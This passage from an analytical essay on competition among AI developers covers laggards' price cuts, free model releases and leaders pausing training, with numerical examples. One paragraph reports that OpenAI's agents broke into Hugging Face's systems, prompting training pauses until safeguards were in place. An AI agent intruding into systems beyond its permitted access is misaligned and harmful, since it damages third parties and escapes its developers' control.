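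Suppose a year ago a model cost 3 to run per million words and its developer charged 6. A laggard now offers a model of the same quality that costs 1 to run. If it charges 2, its price is two-thirds below the old one but still twice its cost, so the whole fall comes from cheaper computing and better methods. If it charges 1.20, it has also given up most of its markup. It loses money on each sale only if it charges less than 1, and even then it may be trying to win customers for next year's revenue, without expecting to learn from them.

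List prices also don't reflect the discounts that large customers may receive or the fixed fee that subscribers pay however much they use. An AI model priced at half as much per word is no cheaper if it needs twice as many words to finish a task. To detect the price cuts that the economic models predict the laggard will make, one would need to know each company's running costs and its price per completed task.

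Letting others download a model for free looks like the largest possible price cut. But the developer gives up much of the learning that a low price is supposed to bring, because people who run the model on their own computers need not send back any data. The release may still hurt the leader by taking away paying customers. In that case, it serves the advantage-denying motive described in earlier sections but does little for the advantage-building one.

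### When a leader stops

A leader may also slow down by choice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary mentions this pause in connection with OpenAI's research post in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that the company had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

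If rivals keep working, each week of complete standstill shortens the leader's lead by a week, which is a lot in a field where the median leader has kept first place for seven weeks. The loss is even larger if each advance speeds up the next. In the previous section's example of two laboratories three months apart, with a feedback exponent of 1.5, the leader had four times the laggard's capability after eighteen months. A two-week standstill during that time would reduce the ratio to 3.0. With an exponent of 1, the ratio would fall only from 1.28 to 1.24.

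The actual pauses delayed OpenAI and Anthropic less than a complete stop of the same length would have, because each company stopped only part of its work. The pauses also make the rankings for late 2026 harder to interpret. If a rival takes first place soon after a pause, that may not show which company's research would otherwise have been faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. If two laboratories stopped for the same two weeks, the gap between them would be the same when they resumed.
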